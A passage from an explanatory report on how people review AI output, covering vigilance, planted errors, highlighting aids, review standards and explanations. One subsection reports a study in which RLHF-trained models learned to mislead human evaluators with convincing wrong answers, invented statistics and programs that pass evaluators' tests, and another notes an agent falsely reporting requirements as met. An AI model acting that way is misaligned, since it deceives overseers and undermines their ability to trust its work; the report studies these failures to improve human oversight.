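People also tend to find fewer targets the longer they work, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. In the four-hour study of airport screeners described earlier, searches became shorter after the first hour. If reviewers of AI output follow the same pattern, a break or a change of task within the first hour would mainly improve search. The study did not test breaks, so it can't show whether they restore performance or how long they should be.

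A team can check whether its own reviewing gets worse over time by placing seeded errors at random points in the day. If reviewers catch fewer of them late in a session and also raise fewer false alarms, they may be searching less, and the team could try shorter sessions. If they catch fewer but raise as many false alarms as before, they may be getting worse at telling errors from sound work.

### Planting errors in live work

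Many countries require airports to use *threat image projection*, software that inserts a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who reports the weapon learns immediately that it was a test. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. As far as their account shows, the airports were not assigned at random, and performance data from the system are classified, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

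Controlled experiments offer better evidence, though from much simpler tasks. Wolfe and colleagues interrupted a search for rare targets with a short burst of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that this was the only one of the seven remedies they tried that improved detection of rare targets, and that it also increased false alarms.

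Becker and colleagues compared such a burst with planted targets scattered through the work. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays for a letter that appeared in 10% of them. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either together in the middle or scattered throughout. Both methods improved detection, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. However, false alarms were unlikely in this task because a T is easy to distinguish from an L once a person looks at it. Reviewers of AI text judge much more ambiguous cases, so planted errors might lead them to raise more false alarms.

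In the eye-tracking experiment, planted targets mainly improved search:

| Outcome for real targets | No planted targets | Planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 68% | 76% |
| Missed without looking at the target | 18% | 13% |
| Missed after looking at the target | 14% | 12% |

The rise in reported targets and the fall in targets people missed without looking at them were both statistically significant, but the fall in targets they missed after looking was not. People looked first at letters that resembled the planted targets, rather than looking at more letters overall before giving up.

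This explains why the benefit is narrow. In an experiment where the planted target was always a T, for example, people got better at finding Ts but not Os. Planting wrong doses might likewise help reviewers find other wrong doses, but not omissions. A team therefore needs a varied set of planted errors, based on the errors its AI system makes. Feedback is useful but may not be essential, because even without it, planted targets helped people find the kind of target the researchers planted most often. The researchers recommend giving feedback anyway, because without it people who miss a planted target never learn it was there.

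Planting errors can add a lot of review time. The eye-tracking experiment added one planted display for every three real ones. Suppose a team used the same ratio with 1,000 real drafts, 2% of which contained an error, and reviewers spent 4.3 minutes on each draft. The 333 planted drafts would take about 24 hours to review. If detection rose by 7.6 percentage points, as in the experiment, reviewers would catch one or two more of the 20 real errors. If each escaped error would have lost the team ten hours, this would save about 15 hours. Planting so many errors is worthwhile only if escaped errors do more harm than that, or if the team also needs the results to measure S and D. Fewer planted errors might be enough, but these experiments did not establish the minimum.

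A second reviewer may be an alternative to planted errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read each case. A second reviewer takes more time than an occasional planted case but also covers kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

How long the benefit lasts is uncertain. In the coding-agent study, people seemed to catch more hidden defects immediately after a visible failure than one task later, but the numbers were too small to be sure. If vigilance fades that quickly, errors spread through the week would help reviewers more than a weekly burst.

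Any planted error must also stay out of real use. Evans and colleagues gave their cases fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from any official reading. A team that plants errors in clinical notes or code needs software that withholds the planted version even if the reviewer approves it.

### Other remedies for rare errors

Researchers have tried several other remedies for rare targets, and most have an obvious equivalent in AI review. None of the experiments in this table or on planted targets used AI output.

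| Remedy | Equivalent in AI review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A delay before people can answer | A minimum time before approval | The effect remained in Wolfe's experiments, though another study found a smaller shift in criterion |
| Half of each display at a time | Drafts in smaller sections | The effect remained |
| Video recording of the searcher | Recorded review sessions | Detection improved overall, but rare targets remained harder to find |
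| Exaggerated reports of missed targets | Telling reviewers they miss more than they do | People reported more targets, but in a mammography task they became too ready to do so |
| A chance to correct the last answer | An undo button after approval | Misses fell |
| Choosing the item most like a target | Asking which claim is most likely to be wrong | The effect disappeared |

The undo button is the easiest of these to add. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses disappear if they can correct themselves. An undo button would therefore help a reviewer who clicks "approve" out of habit and notices the error a moment later, but not one who never opened the source. Telling reviewers they missed more errors than they did, by contrast, requires the manager to deceive them, and reviewers who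 discover this may stop trusting honest feedback.

Asking people to choose the most suspicious item works because they can't give up and report nothing. It would be impractical in baggage screening, since people would pick something out of every harmless bag. When researchers added a second question about whether the chosen item was a target, people again missed rare targets. The method may be more practical in AI review, where a reviewer could choose the most doubtful claim in each draft and check it against its source. Each choice would then lead to one lookup instead of a false rejection, and the reviewer would make the second decision with evidence from the source, which people in the experiment didn't have.

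## Showing reviewers where to look

A team can have software, rather than a reviewer, choose the most doubtful claim in a draft. A *marking aid* highlights the places most likely to contain an error, much as a spellchecker underlines suspect words. It is meant to reduce search failures but can also cause them, because a reviewer who relies on the marks may look less carefully at everything else.

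### The trade between marked and unmarked errors

Vertanen and Kristensson (2008), in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, measured both effects on machine-written text. Sixteen people dictated short paragraphs to speech recognition software and then clicked on the mistakes they found in the transcript. For half the paragraphs, the software underlined its lowest-confidence words in red. Participants had just read each paragraph aloud, so they needed little judgment to recognise a wrong word once they looked at it. The differences between transcripts with and without underlining therefore mostly reflect search.

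| Errors | Caught without underlining | Caught with underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Those the software was unsure of, and so underlined | 81% | 92% |
| Those it was confident about, and so left unmarked | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

The gain on marked errors was statistically significant, but the equally large loss on unmarked errors was not (p = 0.085), so the evidence for it is weaker. Underlining did not significantly change the overall catch rate or the time per paragraph (9.7 seconds with underlining, 9.0 without). People clicked on an average of 4.1 correct words with underlining and 5.4 without, so they were not clicking on everything red.

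Whether marks help overall depends on their *coverage*, the share of errors that the aid marks. The averages in the table imply that the underlining covered about 60% of the errors, which was just enough for the gain to outweigh the loss.

### Marks on medical images

Much of the research on marking aids comes from radiology, where AI marks suspicious places on an image that a radiologist examines. In this research, the AI is the reviewer's aid rather than the thing being reviewed.

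In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists read with and without an AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
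| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Cancers flagged | 81.7% | 87.2% | No (p = 0.06) |
| Healthy cases passed | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | No |
| Share of the breast covered by gaze | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | Yes |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | No |

AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. With AI support, the radiologists looked at less of the breast and spent longer on the cancer, but they didn't reach it any sooner. The improvement may therefore owe more to what they did after first looking at the cancer than to quicker search. The AI's score for each region could also have improved their decisions directly. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release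 on the study, Gommers suggests that low scores reassured the radiologists and high scores prompted a second look. These averages don't separate the cancers that the AI marked from any that it missed, so they can't show whether the gain came with losses on the missed ones.

A smaller experiment does separate them. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) gave three radiologists 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a nodule or larger mass. The researchers drew boxes on the images and presented the boxes as an AI system's output. They boxed 96 of the lesions correctly and left 24 unboxed. They also put a wrong box on 12 of the 60 healthy images.

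With the boxes, radiologists first looked at correctly boxed lesions 1.3 seconds sooner. They also read for 4.9 seconds longer and examined a larger share of the lungs, by 10.5 percentage points, whereas coverage fell in the mammography study. But everyone read with boxes in the first session and without them in the second, so some of the slower, wider search may reflect unfamiliarity with the task.

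Counts calculated from the published percentages show that the three readers used the boxes differently. Each cell gives the count without boxes, then the count with them.

| Reader | Marked lesions found (of 96) | Unmarked lesions found (of 24) | Healthy images flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 → 80 | 14 → 17 | 3 → 14 |
| 2 | 79 → 95 | 16 → 2 | 22 → 11 |
| 3 | 61 → 82 | 11 → 13 | 2 → 8 |

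Reader 2 essentially followed the boxes, finding nearly every marked lesion and almost none of the others. Ten of this reader's 11 false alarms were on healthy images with a wrong box. Readers 1 and 3 found slightly more unmarked lesions than before, but they also flagged many more healthy images, so they seem to have become more willing to call anything a lesion. The average share of lesions found by the three readers rose from 69% to 80%, but this average doesn't show the 14 lesions Reader 2 lost. A team that tests a marking aid should look at each reviewer's results on unmarked errors as well as the average.

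### A fall from 71% to 39%

The loss on unmarked targets can be large even for experienced readers. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme examined 60 mammograms, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers caught a median of 71% of these without AI and 39% with it.

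The researchers suspect a search failure. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes them as attributing the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". In these cases, the readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without. Sources differ on which cases also had shorter looks. The researchers' abstract reports a fall from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds on healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, while the AuntMinnie news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the same figures for cancers that the AI missed.

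Either way, these changes seem too small to explain the loss. If people search at random and every miss is a search failure, a catch rate of 71% corresponds to searching for 1.24 times the mean time needed to find a cancer, and 39% to 0.49 times. The readers would have had to cut their search by 60%, but their rate of looks fell by only 6%. They may also have stopped sooner, or looked mainly at regions the AI had marked. We can't tell from a rate averaged over the whole image whether they looked at the cancer.

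The readers' decisions may have changed too. The set included 14 healthy cases with false AI marks, and the readers flagged fewer of those with AI, with the median falling from 79% to 61%. If marks simply made readers more likely to object, the median should have risen. The AI displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a low score may have reassured the readers. In one healthy case that AuntMinnie describes, the marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers flagged a false abnormality without AI, and two did with it.

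So the readers called fewer cases cancer in both groups, as they would with a stricter criterion. The loss probably came from both search and decision, but we can't tell from these results how much came from each. To estimate that, the researchers would need to check whether each reader's gaze reached each cancer they missed, and how long it stayed there. The readers also used AI only in the second round, and always in that round, so any other change over the six weeks would look like an effect of the AI.

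The study doesn't show that AI made these readers worse overall, because the researchers deliberately included many AI mistakes. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. Another study in the same journal found that AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. In a third study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support reduced the share of cancers detected by 7% and raised the share of healthy cases passed by 28%. AI support also cut the time for two radiologists to read a case from 21 seconds to 13.

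### When to show the marks

Reviewers might avoid over-reliance by searching for themselves before they see any marks. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this on students briefly trained to spot cancers. One in ten mammograms contained a cancer. The detection aid marked 60% of the cancers correctly, put the mark in the wrong place for 20% and showed no mark for the other 20%.

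In the first experiment, the students either saw the marks immediately or could ask for them after giving an initial answer. With immediate marks, they missed 26% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 30% of healthy images. When they had to ask, they missed 32% and raised false alarms on 17%. They asked for the marks on only 34% of images.

In the second experiment, the students always gave an initial answer, then saw the marks and could change it. They missed fewer cancers than when the marks appeared immediately, especially where the mark was in the wrong place, and they didn't raise more false alarms. A team could copy this by hiding the highlights on an AI draft until the reviewer has recorded a first set of errors.

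However, people may hurry the first pass if they know that marks will follow. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of an image on their first search when they expected marks afterwards than when they had no aid. Seeded errors would reveal this, because reviewers would catch fewer of them before the marks appear than they do without the aid.

Explaining the aid's weaknesses may also help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that people who knew the drawbacks of a marking aid relied on it less and still benefited from it. For a draft note, a warning could state what share of errors the aid misses and which kinds.

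### Marks on AI transcripts and translations

An AI system can highlight the words with the lowest confidence scores, but these highlights often miss many of the errors. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine speech recognition systems. Even with the best cut-off for each transcript, the highlights covered only 36% to 64% of the errors, depending on the system, and roughly half the highlighted words were correct. These figures exclude missing words, which have no confidence score.

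The researchers then had 36 people correct three transcripts while listening to the recording. One transcript had no marks, one had about 4% of its words marked, and one had 13% to 21% marked. People reduced the error rate by 47%, 48% and 45%, so the marks made no significant difference. They couldn't pause or replay the audio, which kept the time constant but left them little opportunity to investigate a marked word.

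*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested the marks more fairly. In the study, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts contained 13 planted errors, such as a reversed number or a deleted "not". Six translators had no marks, and each of the other 18 worked with one of three kinds. The first column of figures below shows coverage of the planted errors. The last two show how many serious errors of any kind an average translator left in a sample of the text.

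| Source of the marks | Planted errors marked | Planted errors corrected | Serious errors left, Italian | Serious errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | None | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Changes made earlier by other translators | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| The translation system's own uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| A separate error-detection model | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |

All three kinds of mark helped translators correct more of the planted errors. But even when the marks covered every planted error, translators left 40% of the errors in the text. They may have ignored the marks, or looked at the marked words and judged them acceptable, in which case more marks would not help.

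The benefit did not extend reliably to other errors. Italian translators who saw uncertainty marks left more than twice as many serious errors as those who didn't, while Dutch translators who saw the marks left fewer. Each average comes from only three translators, so differences in skill could explain much of the pattern.

The planted errors also hint at a possible trade-off, in which marks help translators correct marked errors but lead them to miss unmarked ones. Translators corrected 78% of the six errors that the error-detection model marked in both languages, compared with 61% without marks. For the three errors it marked in neither language, they corrected 36% when using the model's marks and 39% without marks. One of these three was an addition that did not belong in the translation. All six translators without marks corrected it, but only three of the six using this model's marks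 did. Three errors are too few to establish that marks make translators miss more unmarked errors.

False alarms were common. Translators changed only 20% to 37% of the marked characters, although this range overstates the problem because correcting a marked word may take only a letter or two. With marks, Italian translators changed 12% to 16% of the text, compared with 5% without them. Dutch translators changed slightly less with marks than without, so the same aid can lead one group to edit more and another to edit less.

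No kind of mark made translators consistently faster. On medical texts, two-thirds of the translators who had used marks were up to twice as slow with them as they were later without them. On social media posts, two-thirds were up to three times as fast with them. Most also said the marks had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results on planted errors suggest that the marks had helped. A team should therefore judge an aid by its results on known errors, not by reviewers' opinions of it.

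### Marks on generated code

For code, the choice of what to mark matters a great deal. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers correct three AI-written Python functions, with ten minutes for each. One function had no marks, one had marks on the *tokens* (short pieces of code) to which the AI had given the lowest probability, and one had marks on the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. The researchers rotated the three functions among these conditions.

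| Measure | No marks | AI's uncertainty | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Marked tokens changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Unmarked tokens changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |

Marking likely edits made people significantly faster than marking code the AI was unsure about, and slightly but not significantly faster than marking nothing. The number of tests passed did not differ significantly. An AI may be unsure of a variable's name because many names would work, so it is often unsure about correct code. One participant ignored the uncertainty marks because there were so many.

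The last row gives no sign that marking likely edits made people neglect unmarked code. With those marks, people changed 13% of the unmarked code. Without any marks, they changed 21% of all tokens, but that figure includes the tokens that most needed changing. They changed about 46% of the tokens that the likely-edit aid would have marked and about 13% of the others, the same as with marks.

Edits are only a rough measure of errors caught, but one unmarked defect allows a more direct check. In a function that converts numbers to base 7, deleting a marked zero was enough to pass the supplied tests, but the code still mishandled a rare input. Three of the nine people who saw marks on likely edits submitted code with this defect, compared with two of the 11 who saw no marks. These groups are too small to show whether the marks made the mistake more likely.

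The likely-edit marks were also unrealistically good. The researchers had other programmers correct the same three functions, then marked the tokens that at least four out of six had changed. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had yet corrected.

### Chatbot answers and AI-written critiques

*HILL* (2024) describes a tool that highlights parts of chatbot answers that may be made up. The tool flagged a problem in 60% of wrong answers to answerable questions and 67% of wrong answers to unanswerable ones. These figures don't show how many errors people catch with the tool. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) cites evidence that highlighting inconsistencies in explanations of factual claims can make people less likely to rely on false ones.

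A general warning that doesn't point to specific passages avoids the problem of unmarked passages. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), people rated the accuracy of genuine and false AI-written text, with or without a warning that such text may contain made-up information. The warning lowered their ratings of false text but had no significant effect on their ratings of genuine text. But such a warning doesn't show reviewers where to look, so it probably suits short answers better than long reports.

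An AI-written critique of code points to a possible error and gives reasons for thinking it is one, so it can affect both search and decision. But in McAleese and colleagues' study, the longer critiques that caught more bugs also contained more invented problems. The best AI reviewer in Litvak's test made about seven comments for each planted error it caught. At two minutes per comment, a person would need 17 hours to check all its comments.

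Neither result shows how many errors a person would catch when given the critiques, or whether they would neglect code the critiques did not flag. A team could test this by planting bugs, recording which ones the AI critique mentions, and comparing how often reviewers catch the mentioned and unmentioned bugs with and without the critique.

### Aids that cover the whole document

Other aids are designed to get the reviewer to look at the whole output. They don't predict where the errors are, so a weak error detector can't mislead the reviewer.

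One method is to show the material one segment at a time. In the first experiment of *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, students looked for the one letter C out of 24 with its gap on the left and reported its colour. They saw either the whole display for 3.6 seconds or its 24 segments in turn for 0.15 seconds each, so the total time was the same. They answered correctly 69.6% of the time with segments and 63.0% with the whole display. Since one guess in four would be right by chance, they found the target an estimated 59% and 51% of the time, respectively.

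A second experiment used crowded cartoon scenes in which the target was sometimes absent. Showing the scenes in segments again raised detection, partly because people got better at telling whether the target was there and partly because they became more willing to say it was. Later experiments suggested that people shown a whole image under time pressure waste some of that time on unhelpful eye movements. Reviewers of text need far longer than 0.15 seconds per claim, so these results are only weak evidence for showing a draft one claim at a time.

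Coverage indicators show people what they have not yet examined. Gaze-based indicators brought no reliable benefit in Drew and Williams's experiments, but an indicator based on activity logs could at least show reviewers which sources they have not opened, so they can open them immediately.

A checklist directs attention to the same items in every document, such as each dose, date and allergy. It can also cover omissions, which a highlighter can't mark unless it can detect where the missing text belongs. But a checklist may draw attention away from errors it doesn't cover, as the hint about corrosion did in the FAA experiment. Adding a final item for any other errors might reduce this risk, though a team would need to test it with errors that aren't on the list.

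### When a marking aid does net harm

Let m be the aid's coverage, A the chance that a reviewer catches a marked error and B the chance that they catch an unmarked one. Then

overall catch rate = m × A + (1 − m) × B

In Vertanen and Kristensson's experiment, A was 0.92 and B was 0.71. Take the highest and lowest coverage that Kuhn and colleagues found among speech recognition systems, 64% and 36%. With the better system,

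0.64 × 0.92 + 0.36 × 0.71 = 0.84

and with the worse one,

0.36 × 0.92 + 0.64 × 0.71 = 0.79

| Coverage | Catch rate without marks | Catch rate with marks | Change per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 81% | 84% | 3 more caught |
| 36% | 82% | 79% | 3 fewer caught |

The worse system does net harm even though every marked error is easier to catch. The aid breaks even when

coverage = loss on unmarked errors / (gain on marked errors + loss on unmarked errors)

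Here both the gain and the loss are 11 percentage points, so the aid must mark more than half of all errors to be useful. If the gain stayed at 11 points but the loss were 32, as it was for the cancers the AI missed, the aid would have to mark at least 74% of all errors. The system with 64% coverage would then also do harm.

The reviewer's judgment also limits the gain. If marks affect only search, they can't raise the catch rate for marked errors above D. For the reviewer in the earlier examples, with an S of 0.60 and a D of 0.80, perfect marks could raise that rate by at most 32 points, compared with 12 if D were 0.30. A reviewer with a lower D therefore gains less from the same marks and, if the loss on unmarked errors is the same, needs higher coverage to break even.

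A good average can also hide a drop in how often reviewers catch one kind of error. If software marks 80% of wrong numbers but no omissions, reviewers may catch more wrong numbers and fewer omissions. A team should calculate coverage separately for each kind of error in its answer key and, before turning on the software, have reviewers check for the kinds it can't mark.

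## Helping reviewers judge what they have found

A marking aid can bring a reviewer to a false sentence, but the reviewer may still accept it. Preventing such decision failures means helping reviewers tell wrong claims from right ones. This is harder with AI output than with glass or rivets, because the usual warning signs are often missing. Careless human authors who get facts wrong also tend to misspell words and contradict themselves, so readers learn to distrust rough writing. A language model writes false statements as fluently as true ones, and often gives a plausible reason for them, such as the worsening diabetes that supposedly explained the higher dose.

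### Errors that win approval

Training can make errors more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. If raters approve wrong answers that sound right, training rewards those answers too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on two small open models of the time. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge an AI-written program and could run their own tests on it. Each row below compares a model's outputs before and after training.

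| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. The evaluators tried at least as hard, spending slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and using the full three minutes on the questions both times.

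The evaluators had become less sensitive, not simply more lenient. For programs, approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and mistaken verdicts by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. If the evaluators had only become more lenient, they would also have rejected fewer correct programs.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory. After training, they were more consistent, and some included invented statistics. The model's wrong programs also became harder to read, and some passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas its wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test.

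Many of these misses may have been what inspection research calls search failures. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which take 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. A reader with three minutes could have covered only a fifth of a passage. An evaluator whose tests all passed never saw the evidence against the program. The experiment shows that errors became harder to catch, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from evaluators misjudging evidence they had seen.

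When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models improved and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the problem was a reward based on imperfect human judgment, not reinforcement learning itself. The percentages come from two small models, so they are a poor guide to current systems.

### Agreeing on what counts as wrong

Reviewers can also reach different verdicts because they apply different standards. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed this in the first of three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an AI agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm gave the agent several tasks, including finding all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. One participant noticed that the agent had returned only five of the six, but thought this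 was "probably good enough".

Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, based on the average, the highest or the weekend price. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's price, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them then found the right answer.

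A written standard would settle such questions before the review. For the aquarium, it could specify the weekend price and require a source for every figure. For clinical notes, it could require every stated cause to appear in the record. Comparison samples make the standard easier to apply, as with the printed yardstick that some of Rebsamen and colleagues' lens inspectors used. The most useful samples for AI text are probably pairs of claims in which one barely meets the standard and the other barely fails it.

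A shared standard can improve a team's results even if nobody's judgment improves. The three reviewers in the earlier example all had a sensitivity of 1.68 but very different criteria. Together, they rejected 75% of the wrong statements and 25% of the right ones, which gives a sensitivity of only 1.35. If they all used the same criterion, the team's sensitivity would be 1.68.

Direct evidence for AI review is thin. The written rubric in Fox and colleagues' audit guided AI graders, and people may respond differently.

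### When the process looks reasonable

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways to summarise an agent's work. A flowchart showed its actions in order. A short text explained the answer, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, again with screenshots. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, each judged two wrong results and one right result with each type of summary.

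| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Participants could also answer that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. Participants did best with the specification on both wrong and right results, so it did not just make them more suspicious. But each summary came with its own three tasks, and the specification's tasks may have been easier. Participants also spent over two minutes longer per result with the specification than with the other summaries.

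People who accepted wrong results often cited the agent's method. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A sensible plan is weak evidence for a result, because an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong price. The flowchart displayed the plan prominently, while such details were in the screenshots.

Evidence could mislead people too. One participant accepted a wrong result because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others opened only some of the screenshots for a claim and believed they had checked thoroughly. Another participant pointed out that following an agent's citations keeps the reviewer to the sources the agent chose, even if there is a better one.

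### A faster display with the same number of misses

In the third study, a controlled comparison, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's full log and linked each entry to the relevant text, screenshot and website. Twelve new participants judged four results with this display and four with the standard one. Half the results in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per result and could use the web freely. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the published averages.

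| Measure | Standard display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Time to reject a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s |
| Time to accept a wrong result | 252 s | 234 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong result (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right result (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

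Participants rejected wrong results 41 seconds sooner with the new display, but they caught no more of them. Their accuracy was slightly higher only because they raised two fewer false alarms.

Links can help people find things faster without changing their judgment, because they shorten the route to the evidence but don't affect how people interpret it. Someone who would recognise a wrong price reaches it sooner, but links don't stop someone else from accepting it. The display also repeated some of the agent's mistakes, because the researchers wrote the entries from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick beside that requirement.

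Those ticks may explain the rise in confidence. Participants using the standard display were much less confident about results they wrongly accepted than about those they rightly accepted, so a manager could have used low confidence to choose cases for a second look. This difference disappeared with the redesigned display.

The misses may have been search failures rather than decision failures. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A cued test on the 11 misses with each display could have shown how many people would have recognised the error with the evidence in front of them. The times also cover the whole review, not just the search.

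The study had only 24 wrong results per display. Even if every judgment were independent, the catch rate would have had to rise from 54% to about 89% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, so it could easily have missed a smaller but useful one. The time saving is also uncertain, with the researchers estimating it at 0.65 standard deviations and a 95% interval from 1.54 faster to 0.12 slower. Many participants also did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden differences between the displays that would appear in hurried everyday use.

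### Explanations and reasoning traces

Explanations might help reviewers judge a result, but reviewers can also treat them as a reason to trust it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes earlier disappointing results partly to tasks that people could easily do without help and to explanations that were too hard to follow. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations in that paper's five experiments, with 731 people, reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. A quotation and a page number might make a legal claim quick to check, but three paragraphs of argument might take longer to check than the claim itself.

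*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) compared full, partial and no explanations of AI suggestions. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, which were meant to make people think for themselves, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. In both tasks, people could check a suggestion using what was on the screen, for instance by adding up the distances along a route. A full explanation of a patient's treatment may not help as much if the reviewer hasn't opened the record that contradicts it.

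Many AI systems now show a *reasoning trace*, a series of written steps towards an answer, although these steps may not reflect how the model reached it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for these traces in a study of 50 people. The traces came from GPT-5 and covered arithmetic, logic and factual questions. The researchers planted a single error, such as a wrong calculation, in some traces and asked participants which step was wrong, if any.

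| Format | Chosen as overall favourite | Errors located | False alarms on sound traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 96% | 7.7% |
| One of several attempts, with an agreement score | 0% | 73% | 12.5% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 57% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 91% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52% | 17.4% |

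Participants liked the plan format best, but located far fewer errors with it than with plain steps. They also raised more false alarms, so a stricter or looser criterion for flagging errors can't explain the difference. Headings and plans may make a trace look organised without making any step easier to check.

The false alarm rates are uncertain because each participant judged only one trace in each format. The lowest rate probably represents two false alarms, and the highest five. The formats also contained different kinds of error, since the researchers planted errors in factual questions in only two of the six. The large gap between plain steps and plans in locating errors is harder to attribute to chance, but it still needs testing on more problems.

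### Recording a judgment first

A reviewer who reads the AI's conclusion first may let it influence how they interpret all the evidence. Researchers have therefore tried *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

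| Outcome | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced reliance on wrong suggestions but did not noticeably improve overall accuracy. People rejected 52% of wrong suggestions with forcing and 36% without it, but the averages imply that they also rejected more right ones (about 33% instead of 28%). Those rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without. Judgment may therefore have improved a little, but much of the change was a greater willingness to reject suggestions. People who worked without the AI still did far better on the questions it got wrong.

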